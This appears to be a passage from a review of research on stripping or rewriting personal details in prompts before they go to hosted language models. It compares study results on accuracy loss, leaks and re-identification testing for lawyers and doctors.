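Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, used a local model twice. It first rewrites the user's request without private details and sends that to the hosted model. When the answer comes back, it combines the answer with the original request, which never left the user's computer. The researchers tried this on 237 real chatbot requests that contained personal information, such as job applications and business emails. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, tested a similar arrangement on medical exam questions to which they had added irrelevant personal details. Both teams ran versions with the same small local model, Llama 3.1 8B:

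| What answered the question | PAPILLON: answers judged at least as good as the original chatbot's | Need to Know: medical questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, full question | 88.2% | 79.5% |
| Hosted model, detected details removed | 77.2% | 64.2% |
| Local model alone, full question | 81.5% | 60.7% |
| Local model rewrites, hosted model helps | 85.5% | 66.7% |

Simply removing details lowered the score by 11 points in one test and 15 in the other. On the everyday requests, it did worse than using the local model alone. Rewriting did better, but on those requests it beat the local model alone by only four points, or about nine of 237 requests. As local models improve, there is less reason to send a disguised question to a hosted model, because the asker can give a local model the full facts without anyone else seeing them.

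On the medical test, which matters more for doctors, the system answered 13% fewer questions correctly than the hosted model did with the full questions, even with the best rewriting. Details that identify a patient often also determine the diagnosis.

Huang and colleagues therefore trained their rewriter to keep the details a task needs, rather than remove everything that looks sensitive. For example, it should keep a peanut allergy in a request for hiking snacks but remove it from a request for help renaming files. The rewriter left an unnecessary sensitive detail in 8.0% of general requests, compared with 89.6% for Presidio. But when a second model judged the rewritten questions by broader criteria, it found a leak in 68.4% of them. The most common leak was a combination of clues that could identify someone, which is the main danger in a hypothetical question.

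Rewriting can also add details or change the question. Across the systems that the team compared, 7.2% of rewritten questions contained a sensitive detail that was not in the original. One rewrite added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child who suddenly turned pale. PAPILLON once turned a request to rewrite an email into a question about cheap transport. Users who never read the rewritten version won't know that the answer is to a different question.

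#### How much an asker can safely delete

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*. For each prompt, their software started with the most heavily disguised version and restored details step by step until the model's answer was good enough. With GPT-5 answering ordinary chatbot requests, the software could delete 85.7% of the personal details and generalize another 8.6%, so only 5.7% had to stay. On multiple-choice questions in law and medicine, GPT-5 could do without 97.1% of the details. The smallest model they tested could do without only 19.3% of the details in ordinary requests.

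The two teams removed different things from different questions, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 15-point loss on medical questions. Zhou and colleagues kept only the law and medicine questions that all nine of their models answered correctly five times in a row. These were easy questions that the models could probably still answer with some detail missing, and some may have been in the models' training data. Presidio replaces dates and times wherever it finds them, so it probably deleted ages and the duration of symptoms.

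In the study, deleting a detail protected it better than generalizing it. Attackers recovered 3% to 8% of deleted details and 6% to 15% of generalized ones. When models were asked to choose which details to remove, they mostly kept more than they needed and tended to generalize details they could have deleted. A lawyer who asks a chatbot which facts matter will therefore probably get a list that is too long.

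The test closest to legal practice provides the least evidence about hypotheticals. In *LegalGuardian*, Demir, Otal and Canbaz (2025) used 50 invented prompts to test software that masks names, addresses and case numbers in an immigration lawyer's prompts and restores them in the answer. The two detection models scored 93% and 97% overall on a measure that combines precision and recall, but they caught only 72% and 77% of people's names. Missing about a quarter of the names would be a serious failure in an asylum case.

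The answers to masked and unmasked prompts scored 0.97 to 0.98 out of 1 for similarity in general meaning. But by that measure, "the company must disclose" is also very similar to "the company need not disclose". Demir and colleagues did not check whether the legal advice was right, or whether anyone could identify the client from what remained.

Leaving facts out of a question can make the advice wrong for the client in ways that none of these scores would catch. At level 4, a model could explain the securities rules correctly but not mention that a device maker may also have to report to the health regulator, because nothing in the question suggests that the lawyer's client makes devices.

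### Who sees the original

Anyone who pastes the full facts into an online anonymizer discloses them to the company that runs it, so the rewriting does little good unless it happens on the asker's own machines. Local models do it fairly well. Staab and colleagues found that the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B anonymized text nearly as well as GPT-4, though running it takes a powerful computer. AURA worked about as well when open-weight models did the rewriting as when a hosted model did.

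AURA's first step, though, sends a model to search the web for whatever might identify the subject, and the search company receives those queries. In the tests with open-weight models, a separate model with web search did this step. A law firm that copied the setup would send the search company queries about the client secret it was trying to hide. *GRASP* (2026) avoids the outside models by training a single small model to rewrite a text, attack its own version and check that the meaning has survived, so everything can run locally.

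### Testing the question before sending it

The asker can run a version of the motivated intruder test on a rewritten question, using a local model as the intruder. The test should run in a new session that contains only the rewritten text, since a model that has seen the original will recognize the rewrite. The asker tells the model to name the most likely companies and explain which clues led to each guess.

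Next, the asker adds information that a better-informed reader would have, such as the firm's public client list and any earlier questions about the same matter. The level 2 question might pass the first round and fail this one. The asker then deletes the most useful clue and repeats the test. If the question is about a company, it helps to download the stock exchange's list of companies and their recent announcements beforehand, so that the model can check which ones have a new finance chief without sending a search to anyone.

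This test can miss leaks because the local model may be weaker than the attacker's and, without web access, may overlook a clue that one search would reveal. Most identifications in Wen and Li's experiments depended on search. Like any motivated intruder, the model also lacks inside information.

Testing whether a model can name the person in a question works least well for patients, because a model will almost never be able to name an ordinary one, so nearly every doctor's question would pass. A doctor could instead ask the model to list who might recognize the case and from which detail.

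Passing the test is therefore much weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose half of the questions a lawyer tests would let a strong attacker name the client, and the local model catches 40% of those with no false alarms. Out of 100 questions, it stops 20 and passes 80. The lawyer then sends those 80, and 30 of them would let the attacker name the client.
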